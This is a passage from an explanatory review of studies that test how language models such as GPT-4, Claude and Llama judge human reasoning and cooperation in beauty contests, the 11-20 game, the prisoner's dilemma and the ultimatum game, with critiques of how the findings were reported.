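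The models responded even more strongly to cognitive reflection scores. With p = 2/3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.7 in the high-score condition and 41.9 in the low-score one. A guess of 41.9 is hard to explain as an attempt to win, because in a group of 24 it would be a best response only if the others averaged 64, and people who picked at random would average 50. Claude's guess of 46.7 in the three-player game with angry people would be a best response only if the other two averaged 77.

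A better explanation is that Claude was playing a person with a low score. In one answer that Alekseenko and colleagues quote, it began "As someone with a low cognitive reflection test score" and wrote that it tended to follow its first instinct. It calculated that two thirds of 50 is about 33, then chose 35, a little higher "to be safe". In the high-score condition it also wrote as a member of the group, but it listed the successive steps of 50, 33, 22 and 15, predicted that most opponents would stop at the second or third, and chose 14 to get just below them.

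The prompt allowed the models either to imitate their opponents or to compete against them, because it described the opponents and then told the model that it was just like them. The two public accounts of the study differ on which was intended. HSE University presents the descriptions as information about the opponents, while Dolan writes that the prompts told the models to act as people with high or low scores, and to experience anger. If the models were acting, their guesses should have matched the human averages, but most were too low. Compared with the winning guess, which competing models should have matched, some were too high and others too low. Some answers probably mixed the two approaches, so it is risky to read any single average as a belief about people. The same is true for the game theory audiences, since a model may choose a number near 0 to imitate a game theorist.

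Changes to the rules of the game are easier to interpret because they don't give the model a new role to play. Duffy and Nagel's students chose much higher numbers when the target was half of the highest number instead of half of the mean. The models did too, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rising from 11.0 to 32.5 and GPT-4o's from 15.7 to 30.2. The four models other than Llama averaged between 24 and 33 in this version. Those guesses would be good only if none of the 15 students chose a number above about 65. In a group that size, at least one higher number seems likely, so the models may have underestimated how much a single careless player can raise the target.

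The same four models also guessed higher when the target depended on the median than when it depended on the mean. Gemini's average rose most, from 9.1 to 26.9. Duffy and Nagel found no significant difference between people's guesses in the two versions. The median version gives players little reason to guess higher, since a few very large guesses pull up the mean but leave the median almost unchanged.

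### With two players, no guess is too low

Two of the 16 scenarios have only two players. In these games the lower number always wins, so 0 is a dominant strategy and a player cannot play "too smart". The 2024 models still changed their guesses depending on the opponent, and guessed well above 0 on average.

| | Against a student | Against a member of a conference audience |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 35.6 | 21.7 |
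| GPT-4o | 24.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.5 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 45.5 |

Apart from Llama, the models chose lower numbers than people did, so they would probably have won more than half of their games against people from the same groups, but their guesses were still too high.

In its explanation for one game against a student, GPT-4o correctly named 0 as the equilibrium, but argued that a first-year student without training in game theory would choose between 20 and 30, and picked 22 for itself. Choosing 22 would be reasonable in a large group, but with two players it loses to 20 or 21, while 0 would have beaten every number in GPT-4o's predicted range. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose 0 in one answer, but partly because of an arithmetic mistake. It wrote that if everyone chose 66, two thirds of the average would still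 be 66, when it would be 44.

Alekseenko and colleagues also searched the explanations for terms from game theory. The phrase "Nash equilibrium" appeared in about a third of Gemini's explanations and a quarter of GPT-4o's. The word "dominant" appeared in 3.5% of Gemini's and in less than 1% of every other model's. Such counts can miss reasoning that is worded differently. Few of Claude's answers contain the word "opponent", for example, though the two quoted above clearly discuss what others will do. But when Alekseenko and colleagues read the explanations for content, the newer models did no better. Dolan reports that the researchers found no answer in which a model correctly explained the dominant strategy of the two-player game.

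Four of the five 2024 models guessed higher against one student than against 17. Alekseenko and colleagues describe this as in line with economic intuition, and it matches what people did in Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment, but a player who understands both games would guess lower against one student.

The two-player game helps to separate weak reasoning from a wrong opinion of others, as it did with Grosskopf and Nagel's students. A model that guesses 24 against one student has not overestimated the student. Its guesses in larger groups may come from a similar rough procedure, starting from the familiar sequence of 50, 33 and 22 and going further down for opponents who sound clever. The model would then seem to hold beliefs about how deeply each group reasons without having worked out a best response to any group.

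### Small and large Llama models err in opposite directions

In the first version of the study, Llama 3.1 8B was the exception to almost every result. It seems to have stayed near the middle of the scale in most games, and the human average happened to be close to that in one of them. In that game, Nagel's with p = 2/3, Llama's average of 35.7 was statistically indistinguishable from the students' 36.7. With p = 1/2, Llama's average rose to 42.1, while the students' fell to 27.1. In the two-player games, Llama gave almost the same number against students and academics.

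The published version includes a separate test of Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Dolan reports that guesses clearly fell as model size increased. The smallest models often guessed as high as people or higher, and the largest guessed much closer to 0. Llama 4 Maverick's average of 2.00 in Nagel's game with p = 1/2 fits this trend, although the model is from a later generation and differs in more than size.

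Dolan interprets the trend as a movement towards "the theoretical mathematical optimum". Zero is the equilibrium, but it is not the best guess against the people in these experiments. As the models get larger, their guesses fall from above the human average to near 0 and pass the winning guess on the way, so a medium-sized Llama could do better against students than the largest one. Size appears to bring models closer to the equilibrium, but it may not improve their judgement of people. Guesses that approach 0 whoever the opponents are would suggest that it doesn't.

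Alekseenko and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the wording of the prompt. According to Dolan, paraphrased prompts gave consistent results, though the models were somewhat sensitive to how the task was framed. This makes it less likely that the low guesses were caused by the particular wording, which is a real danger with GPT-4o mini, whose bluffing depended heavily on wording in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit. The checks don't affect the comparison with the winning guess, because guesses can be consistent across prompts whether or not they are good.

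### How the finding became "too smart and losing"

In the first version of the paper, Alekseenko and colleagues do write that language models "tend to overestimate the level of sophistication of their opponents and play lower numbers". They infer this from the gap between the models' guesses and the human averages, but that gap would exist even if the models had judged people perfectly. The only thing they say about losing is that real people would probably beat a player who chooses 0 in a group of more than two. That is a sound point about the equilibrium, but most of the models' average guesses were well above 0.

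HSE University's press release presented this as a finding that the models lose, and applied it to opponents of every kind, from first-year undergraduates to experienced scientists. The 2024 models' results against first-year students in a large group mostly suggest the opposite, since four of the five models guessed too high. The press release also contradicts itself by praising the models for choosing numbers close to 0 against game theorists, on the grounds that such numbers typically win there. But the winning guess among game theorists was about 12, and they were the one group that four of the five 2024 models did seem to overestimate.

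News outlets described the study differently. Avaz's *ChatGPT i Claude pokazuju ograničenja u razumijevanju ljudske racionalnosti*, a Bosnian report, repeated that models often overestimate people's rationality and that numbers near 0 usually win against game theorists. Dolan, by contrast, wrote that the models often outperform humans. The study reports no wins to support either claim. When Dolan interviewed Alekseenko and colleagues, they were more careful and described their results as showing "differences rather than superiority".

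Llama 4 Maverick comes closest to the model in the press release. Its guesses against Nagel's students averaged 2.00, which would be a best response if the students averaged about 4, but they averaged 27. A player who guesses 2 in that game faces a target near 13 and loses to anyone who chooses a number from 3 to 23, and a group of 17 students will almost always include someone who does. The low number may still come from repeating the known equilibrium, or from a literal reading of the sentence about equal skills, rather than from an assumption that students reason well. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72 on the same question, which is about as good as a guess can be.

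## Is the assumed depth of reasoning always too high?

Other researchers have found models that seem to reason less deeply than people, or more deeply in one game and less deeply in another. Most report a level or an average number of steps instead of a guess. A model at level 3 plays as if other people take two steps of reasoning, and one at level 1 plays as if they take none.

Whether an assumed level is too high depends on the other players. When Nagel's students played with p = 2/3, the winning guess was about 24, close to the level-2 choice of 22.2. A level-1 model would underestimate those students' reasoning, and a model at level 3 or above would overestimate it.

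### Models from 2023 playing one another

Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, analysed beauty contests among nine models of the 2023 generation, using data from an earlier experiment by Guo and colleagues. In each of 150 games, one copy of every model chose a number between 0 and an upper limit that varied randomly between games and could be as high as 1,000. The target was two thirds of the mean. The prompt instructed each model to act as "a clever game player" and as rationally as possible, and offered a prize that tied winners would split. It didn't specify whether the other players were people or programs.

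ChatGLM2 never gave a usable answer. The table shows the other eight models' choices, which Lu rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Claude 2 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 1 | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| PaLM | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Baichuan2 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| ChatGLM3 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 | 59.5 | 62.7 |

All eight means are above the 36.7 that Nagel's students averaged. Lu counted steps of reasoning down from 50 and put the models' average levels between 0 and 1.

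Level-1 reasoning was about the right depth for these games. The eight means average 47.7, so the target was typically near 32. The level-1 choice of 33.3 is close to that, while the level-2 choice of 22.2 is about 10 too low. GPT-3.5 chose numbers around 33 most often and earned the most. If its choices reflected an assumption that the others would average about 50, that assumption was nearly correct. But the prompt never mentioned people, so the choices don't show what GPT-3.5 would have assumed about human players.

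The levels also depend on the starting point. When Lu counted down from 100 instead of 50, the same choices gave average levels between 1 and 2.5. For example, GPT-4's most common choice, 44.4, is less than one step below 50 but exactly two steps below 100 (66.7, then 44.4). It would be a best response only if the other players averaged about 70. More likely, GPT-4 ruled out high numbers for two rounds and then chose the highest number left.

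The models also played 30 sessions of six rounds, in which they saw everyone's choices, the target and the winners from up to three earlier rounds. By the last round, Claude 1, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all chose numbers near 0. Their reasoning levels, measured from the previous round's mean, barely rose, and no model's average went above about 1.4. The numbers fell mainly because each round started from a lower mean, as with Nagel's participants. Llama 2 chose roughly at random throughout, and on average it stopped completing the game after the fourth round.

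In another experiment, ten copies of PaLM kept choosing numbers near 50 for five rounds, although any one of them could have won the whole prize by choosing a lower number. When Lu replaced even one copy with GPT-3.5, the remaining copies chose lower numbers too. Their explanations suggest that some of them copied the previous winner's number, which requires no assumption about how deeply other players reason.

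### The 11-20 money request game

Kader and Lee tested six models in the beauty contest and in two games that are less likely to appear in the models' training data. One is the 11-20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein designed in 2012 to measure how many steps of reasoning people use. Two players each request a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one point less than the other also receives a bonus of 20 points.

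Requesting 20 is the obvious choice for someone who doesn't think about the other player, because it earns the most points before any bonus. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 should request 19, which earns 19 + 20 = 39 points. Someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on.

| Request | Level | Expected request of the other player | Points if the expectation is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
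| 20 | 0 | None in particular | 20 |
| 19 | 1 | 20 | 39 |
| 18 | 2 | 19 | 38 |
| 17 | 3 | 18 | 37 |
| 16 | 4 | 17 | 36 |
| 15 | 5 | 16 | 35 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 11 | 9 | 12 | 31 |

Nobody can undercut a request of 11, so the best response to it is 20, and the undercutting starts again. So no pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both players choose their requests at random with particular probabilities.

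Those probabilities follow from the payoffs. Requesting 20 always pays 20, so every other request a player uses must also pay 20 on average. A request of 19 pays an average of 19 + 20 × (the chance that the other player requests 20), which equals 20 if that chance is 5%. The same calculation for lower requests gives a 10% chance of requesting 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Requesting less than 15 would pay less than 20 on average; a request of 14, for example, would pay 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), the game has no other equilibrium.

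In the beauty contest, a model can reach the equilibrium by associating rational play with the lowest number. In the 11–20 game, the same association would lead it to request 11, which pays less than the 20 it could guarantee by requesting 20, unless the other player requests 12. Most people in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment requested 18 or 17, which correspond to level 2 and level 3 reasoning. The best replies to those requests are 17 and 16, respectively.

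### The same model looks deep in one game and shallow in another

Kader and Lee's other unfamiliar game is a two-player guessing game from Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006). Each player has their own range and multiplier, and earns more the closer their guess is to their multiplier times the other player's guess. Suppose player 1 can guess from 100 to 900 with a multiplier of 0.5, and player 2 from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 1.5. If player 1 expects player 2 to guess 300, the middle of his range, her best response is 150. If she expects him to reason one step, she expects him to guess 500, the top of his range, and her best response is 250. Deeper reasoning can move a guess up as well as down, so a habit of choosing low numbers doesn't help.

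Three of the six models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other three, o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model answered 100 times per game. The prompt described the opponents as "human decision makers" and included an instruction to act as one.

Kader and Lee fitted both the level-k model and the cognitive hierarchy model. The table gives τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. Dashes mark language models that failed almost every test question about best responses in the guessing game.

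| | Beauty contest, 11 players, p = 2/3 | Beauty contest, 2 players, p = 2/3 | Beauty contest, 11 players, p = 4/3 | Guessing game | 11-20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
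| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Five of the six models score well above people in the first column, and all six score below them in the last. In the guessing game, only o1-preview scores noticeably higher than people, though the margins of error overlap. It is also the only model that played almost perfectly in the two-player beauty contest, where 0 is the dominant strategy.

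Kader and Lee treat a higher τ as better reasoning, but a player can also reason too many steps ahead. In the standard cognitive hierarchy model, the average guess in the main beauty contest is about 19 for a group with τ = 4 and about 27 for a group with τ = 2.4. The winning guess against ten of Nagel's students would be about 24. By this rough measure, o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 assumed somewhat too much reasoning in people, while GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking assumed slightly too little. The conversion is approximate because Kader and Lee treated every step beyond the fourth as a choice of 0. The margin of error for Claude Sonnet 4 is also wide, running from 0 to 4.23.

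The scores of zero also need careful interpretation. The human score of 0.00 in the first column comes from Nagel's own students, many of whom chose numbers one or two steps of reasoning below 50. The score is still zero because their guesses were very scattered, and the fitting method attributes scatter to random choice.

In the 11-20 game, Kader and Lee counted every request of 15 or less as random, although a player in equilibrium requests 15 a quarter of the time. Their comparison of raw requests indicates that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash requested less than people did, and lower requests correspond to higher levels of reasoning. These two models' scores of 0 may therefore reflect low requests that came from reasoning too many levels deep, or from not reasoning about the opponent at all. GPT-4 and o1-preview requested more than people did, so the finding of shallow play is more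 secure for them.

The cost of undercutting also matters. In a variant of the game, players who request any amount below 20 receive 17 before the bonus, so a lower request doesn't reduce their payment further. In this version, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 0 to 1.64 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's from 1.00 to 1.89, but both stayed below the human score of 2.45.

### One model family at six sizes

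Comparisons between companies' models mix differences in size with differences in training. To avoid this, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested only the open-weight Qwen 2.5 family, at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It compared whole distributions of choices with human data, because a model can match people's average choice without matching how much their choices vary.

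The beauty contest had 18 players, one round and p = 2/3. At moderate temperatures, guesses fell as model size rose from 0.5 to 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Four sizes would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The other two sizes don't fit it. The largest model chose 44.44 almost every time at every temperature, the same number that GPT-4 favoured in Lu's data.

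The 3-billion-parameter model's average guess depended on quantisation, which sets how precisely the parameters are stored. It was about 0.9 with 4 bits per parameter, 44.5 with 8 bits and 39.2 with 16 bits. Researchers usually choose this setting to save memory, but here the model would seem to assume almost perfect rationality in others at 4 bits and hardly any reasoning at 8 or 16.

Teo studied the settings more fully in a public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token contributed pays all four players 0.4 tokens each, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens on it while the group as a whole gains. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy for a player who cares only about their own earnings. Teo ran all 360 combinations of the settings below.

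| Setting | Effect on contributions |
|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models varied more in the first round and gave less in rounds 6 to 10 |
| Temperature | Higher temperature made first-round choices more varied and slightly higher |
| Instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) | Raised contributions, with by far the largest effect on the first round |
| Wording | No overall effect, but competitive wording raised small models' first contributions and lowered large models' |
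| Quantisation | No overall effect |

No combination reproduced the human distribution. Raising the temperature only spread a model's choices around a single peak, whereas people's choices form several clusters. Pooling models with different settings came closer, increasing the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

People's contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while those of models of every size rose slightly on average. When the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing as before at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning for a type of game and keeps it throughout.

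The public goods game is a poor test of that conclusion. A selfish player contributes nothing whether it reasons at level 1 or level 5, so contributions measure cooperation more than depth. The beauty contest does separate levels, but Teo ran it for only one round, and models change their numbers when the game is repeated. Kader and Lee had groups of eleven copies of the same model play ten rounds, and all the models except Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to the equilibrium. Lu's results suggest that both findings could be partly right, because a model can respond to the last round's mean while still taking only about one step of reasoning from it each time.

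### Why the estimates disagree

The studies asked the models to do different things.

| | Models | Other players, according to the prompt | Role given to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alekseenko and colleagues | 2024 and 2025 | Students, experts and other groups | A member of the same group |
| Lu | 2023 generation | Not described | A clever, rational player |
| Kader and Lee | 2023 to 2025 | People | A human decision maker |
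| Teo | Qwen 2.5 | Not described | A player trying to win |

Newer models seem to reason more deeply in the beauty contest. Kader and Lee gave all six models the same prompts, and in the versions with p below 1, each company's reasoning model scored higher than its older one, with one exception: when the target depended on the median, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.45 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.87. But model generation can't explain all the differences between studies, because GPT-4's results differed between two of them. Its guesses averaged 41 in Lu's data, which is less than one step below 50, while Kader and Lee estimated 2.39 steps for it in a game with the same fraction.

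One likely reason is familiarity with the standard game. Kader and Lee used the usual range of 0 to 100, for which textbooks list the answers 50, 33 and 22. The random upper limits in Lu's data make that list harder to use. The version with p = 4/3 also supports this explanation. Its target is above the mean, so each step of reasoning leads to a higher number and the equilibrium is 100. Five of the six models scored 0, and Kader and Lee suggest that models have mostly seen examples in which the numbers go down.

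Kader and Lee's prompts also contained worked examples, including one with an average of 20 and a target of 13.3, which a model could take as hints about how people play. Small changes in wording also affected the scores. When the prompt no longer stated the number of players, GPT-4's score fell from 2.39 to 0.83 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 4.00 to 2.15, although an example still described a game with 11 players. The scores should have changed little if they measured a settled belief about people.

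The role matters because a model that acts as a human decision maker may be simulating a person, not competing against one. In that case its level describes how it thinks people choose, so the level it attributes to people is the same as its own instead of one lower. For the models that scored near 2.4 in the main beauty contest, this changes whether the depth they assumed was too high. They expected slightly too little reasoning from Nagel's students if they were competing, but too much if they were simulating people. Their average was near 27, compared with the students' 37.

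### Tests of 2026 models

The newest model in the three studies is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, so none of these depth estimates covers a frontier model released in 2026. The tests of newer models measure other things.

Zhang and Sarkar included the 11-20 game in their tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models. Because the prompts described the opponent's depth or showed its past moves, the results don't show how deeply these models would expect an unknown person to reason.

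The benchmark in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) also includes a game called "11-20", but with different rules. Both players receive their requests if these add up to 20 or less. Otherwise, only the player with the lower request receives it, and ties are split. Two requests of at least 11 always add up to more than 20, so the first rule never applies and it always helps to undercut the other player. The equilibrium is therefore for both players to request 11, although the benchmark's description gives it as 15. Scores from this game can't be compared with those from Kader and Lee's, where a request of 11 would be badly wrong.

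*BehaviorBench* pits 2026 models against recorded human choices in beauty contests, but its win rates don't show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high. Guesses that were too low would suggest that the models expected too much reasoning from people.

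## Do language models expect others to be more cooperative than they are?

Testing whether a model overestimates other players' goodwill requires a game in which trusting them can help or hurt the model. Guesses in a beauty contest can't be used for this because the players have almost nothing to cooperate about.

### When trust pays

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, Ann moves first, and Ben sees her move before making his own. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 5.

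If Ben cares only about his own points, he defects whatever Ann does, because he gets 5 points instead of 3 if she cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if she defects. Ann should then defect too. But many people return a favour. Suppose Ben returns cooperation with probability q and always answers defection with defection. Ann earns 3q on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she should cooperate only if q is above 1/3.

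Suppose Ann believes that q is 1/2 when it is really 1/4. She expects 1.5 points from cooperating but gets 0.75. Defecting would have earned her 1, so she loses a quarter of a point per game by being too optimistic. If q were really 0.4, her belief would still be too high, but she would lose nothing, because cooperating would earn her 1.2. Optimism about q hurts her only when her belief is above 1/3 and the true value is below it.

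Ben might also cooperate after Ann defects, out of generosity or by accident. If he does so with probability r, defecting earns her 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r, so she should cooperate only if 3q > 1 + 4r. Her optimism is therefore a reason to cooperate if she expects Ben to reward cooperation, but a reason to defect if she expects him to be kind whatever she does.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both players move at the same time, Ben can't react to Ann's move, so q and r are the same number. Defecting then always earns her more, 1 + 4q against 3q, and the gap grows with the cooperation she expects. So optimism alone can't explain why a model cooperates in a one-shot simultaneous game. (Expectations matter again when the game is repeated, because the other player can respond in later rounds.)

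### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 expected of people

Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, used the sequential prisoner's dilemma to measure models' expectations as well as their moves. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 5.

Bauer and colleagues wrote a prompt that called the moves A and B and described the other player as "another human", though no live person took part. They asked the model for five answers: its move if it went first, its reply to defection, its reply to cooperation, and the chance that the other person would cooperate after each possible first move. They ran the prompt 200 times with GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2023 and 200 times with GPT-4 in August 2023. They compared the answers with those of 96 people who had played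 the same game and stated their expectations in an earlier experiment.

| Chance that the second mover cooperates | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by GPT-3.5 | 59% | 69% |
| Stated by GPT-4 | 65% | 59% |
| Stated by people | 49% | 20% |
| **What people actually did** | **47%** | **16%** |

People predicted one another's cooperation well on average, but both models expected far too much of it, and their error was larger after a defection. GPT-4 overestimated cooperation by 18 percentage points for people whose counterpart had just cooperated and by 43 points for people whose counterpart had just defected.

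GPT-4 underestimated how much people's cooperation depends on what the other player has done. The first mover's choice changed people's cooperation rate by 31 percentage points, while GPT-4 predicted a change of only about 6. GPT-3.5 got the direction wrong and predicted that people would cooperate more with someone who had defected than with someone who had cooperated.

These stated beliefs are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The models gave them after their moves, in the same answer, so they may have fitted the beliefs to the moves. All 200 runs used the same wording, with A for defection and B for cooperation, so they show how much the answers vary under that wording but not whether different wording would change them. Three of the models' four averages also lie between 59% and 65%, which might happen if the models gave a vaguely hopeful number whenever they were asked whether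 a stranger will cooperate.

### The moves did not follow from the expectations

With the payoffs in this experiment, cooperating earns the first mover 30q + 5(1 − q) on average, and defecting earns 50r + 10(1 − r). Cooperating is better when

q > 0.2 + 1.6r.

Once r reaches 50%, the right-hand side is 1, and no belief about returned cooperation is high enough. Both models' average estimates of r were above 50%. The next table applies these formulas to the average beliefs and shows how often each group cooperated as first mover.

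| Beliefs used | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | How often the group cooperated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's | 19.8 | 37.5 | 24% |
| GPT-4's | 21.3 | 33.5 | 88% |
| People's | 17.2 | 17.8 | 56% |
| **People's actual behaviour** | **16.8** | **16.4** | – |

GPT-4 cooperated in 88% of runs, even though defecting would have earned it about 12 points more by its own figures. If it was trying to earn points, this is a large gap between its beliefs and its actions. GPT-3.5 mostly chose the move that would earn it more by its own figures.

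A player who shared GPT-4's optimistic beliefs and cared only about points would have defected, so the optimism did not lead GPT-4 to cooperate by making cooperation seem worth more points. GPT-4 also lost almost no points as first mover because of its optimism. Cooperating and defecting earn nearly the same against the people in the earlier experiment, and 96 people are too few to tell which was better.

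The models gave up far more as second movers, a role that requires no guess about the other player because the first move is already known. The last column below assumes that the first mover is a person who cooperates 56% of the time.

| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Average points as second mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player who only wants points | 0% | 0% | 32.4 |
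| People | 47% | 16% | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 69.5% | 23.6 |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 68.5% | 20.5 |

Beliefs about people, whether right or wrong, don't explain why GPT-4 cooperated with known defectors more than two thirds of the time. Each time it cooperated, it scored 5 points less than it would have by defecting, and the other player scored 40 more.

### Did the models misjudge people or care about them?

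A generous player might make all of these moves on purpose. Bauer and colleagues tested this with a standard economic model, due to Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which a player gives some weight to the other player's payoff. The weight is ρ (rho) when the player is ahead or level, and σ (sigma) when she is behind. The value of an outcome is

- (1 − ρ) × own points + ρ × the other's points, if she is ahead or level
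- (1 − σ) × own points + σ × the other's points, if she is behind.

If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can cooperate, which gives each player 30 points, or defect, which gives her 50 and the first mover 5. Cooperating is worth 30 to her and defecting is worth 50 − 45ρ, so she cooperates if ρ is at least 4/9. If the first mover defects, she can defect, which gives each player 10 points, or cooperate, which gives her 5 and the first mover 50. Defecting is then worth 10 to her and cooperating is worth 5 + 45σ, so she cooperates if σ is at least 1/9.

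For each run, they checked whether some pair of weights made the player's moves optimal given the player's stated beliefs. Such a pair existed for 97% of GPT-4's runs, 84.5% of GPT-3.5's and 79% of the people. Pure self-interest fitted only 2.5% of GPT-4's runs and 0.5% of GPT-3.5's, compared with 26% of the people. They concluded that GPT-4 pursues a goal more consistently than people do, and described its behaviour as "hyper-rationally" maximising social welfare.

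The 97% figure is less impressive because the same procedure also fitted 72.5% of a set of randomly generated answers. This was partly because it chose separate weights for each combination of moves.

More importantly, the fit hardly tests the beliefs. In 127 of the 200 runs, GPT-4 cooperated in every situation. Under the weights fitted to those runs, ρ = 1 and σ = 1/9, a player values being exploited at 10, the same as mutual defection, and exploiting the other player at only 5. Cooperating therefore brings her at least 10 and defecting at most 10, so she should cooperate whatever she expects the other player to do. In another 42 runs, GPT-4 opened with cooperation and then copied the other player's move. The weights fitted to those runs make cooperation optimal unless the player thinks that others will almost never return it. A model that habitually picked the cooperative option, without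 any beliefs about people, would have scored just as well on these 169 runs.

Lower weights would also explain GPT-4's moves. At the lowest values that fit a player who always cooperates (4/9 and 1/9), cooperating is the best first move if the other player is at least as likely to cooperate after cooperation as after defection. GPT-4's average estimates, 65% and 59%, meet that condition. So its moves make sense for a player who cares about others, and the belief-action gap appears only if we assume that GPT-4 should have been maximizing its own points. Bauer and colleagues deliberately gave the models no goal, so that assumption comes from outside the experiment.

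There is some evidence that beliefs and moves were connected. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the cooperation GPT-4 expected in return, it was 9 points more likely to cooperate as first mover. For people the increase was 5 points, and GPT-3.5 showed no clear relationship. GPT-4's predictions also resembled its own replies. In the runs where it always cooperated as second mover, it expected people to return cooperation 69% of the time, compared with 44% in the few runs where it never did. People showed the same pattern, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. But the predictions came after the moves, so the moves may have influenced them.

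GPT-4's stated expectations of how cooperative people would be seem to have been too high, and its choices also seem to have favoured the other player even when there was nothing to predict. Only the high expectations are a mistake about people, and in this game they would have made a selfish player less cooperative.

*Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* (Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld, 2025), a later version of the study, repeated the exercise with GPT-4 Turbo. That model also cooperated more than people and expected too much cooperation from them, and the same kind of preference model could explain its decisions. The paper is more cautious than the 2023 version, concluding that GPT may be a poor stand-in for people's actual decisions even if it reflects the preferences behind them. All three models are now several generations old, and results from the GPT-4 family may not hold for models released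 in 2026.

### What an offer has to survive

The ultimatum game, a bargaining game, tests what one player expects another to accept. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest positive amount.

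*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarises decades of ultimatum game experiments with people, in which proposers offer around 40% of the sum on average and responders often reject offers below 20%.

The proposer's expected payoff is the share she keeps times the chance that the responder accepts. The acceptance rates in this example are invented, but they rise with the offer, as they do when people play.

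| Offer out of 10 | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 9 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 35% | 8 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 65% | 7 | 4.55 |
| **4** | **90%** | **6** | **5.40** |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.00 |

A proposer who thinks that people accept any positive offer offers 1 and expects to keep 9, but she averages 1.35, a quarter of what she could have earned by offering 4. A proposer who thinks that people refuse anything less than half offers 5 and earns only 0.40 less than she would by offering 4. With acceptance rates like these, overestimating people's tolerance of unfair offers loses a proposer much more than underestimating it.

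A proposer who makes a low offer of 1 may expect a calculating responder who accepts any offer, or an easygoing one who doesn't mind getting less. The first belief overestimates self-interested rationality and the second overestimates goodwill, but we can't tell from the offer alone which one she held.

A generous offer is also ambiguous, because the proposer may fear rejection or may want to share. Economists separate these motives with the dictator game, in which the other player cannot reject what the proposer gives. If someone gives 10% in the dictator game and offers 40% in the ultimatum game, they are probably offering the additional 30 percentage points to avoid rejection.

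### Language models as responders

A model could make bad offers because it fails to predict that people reject unfair ones. Early evidence suggests that language models could predict this before ChatGPT was released. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) described a split of $10 between two named people and had models complete the text with the responder's decision. Acceptance rates from the model they call LM-5 closely followed those of real people. Its simulated responders almost always accepted half or more, and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. With smaller models, the simulated responders accepted fair and unfair offers equally often.

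In this simulation task, LM-5 could reproduce how people respond, but a model might not use the same knowledge when deciding what to offer. Newer models' offers suggest that they often don't.

### Ten models make offers

Polachek and colleagues tested ten models as proposers between February 2025 and January 2026. They copied an experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run in villages in northeast India, with sums to split ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees. At the time, the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Each model answered 150 times per condition in both the ultimatum game and a dictator version.

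The table averages over the four sums that people also faced. The dictator averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each sum.

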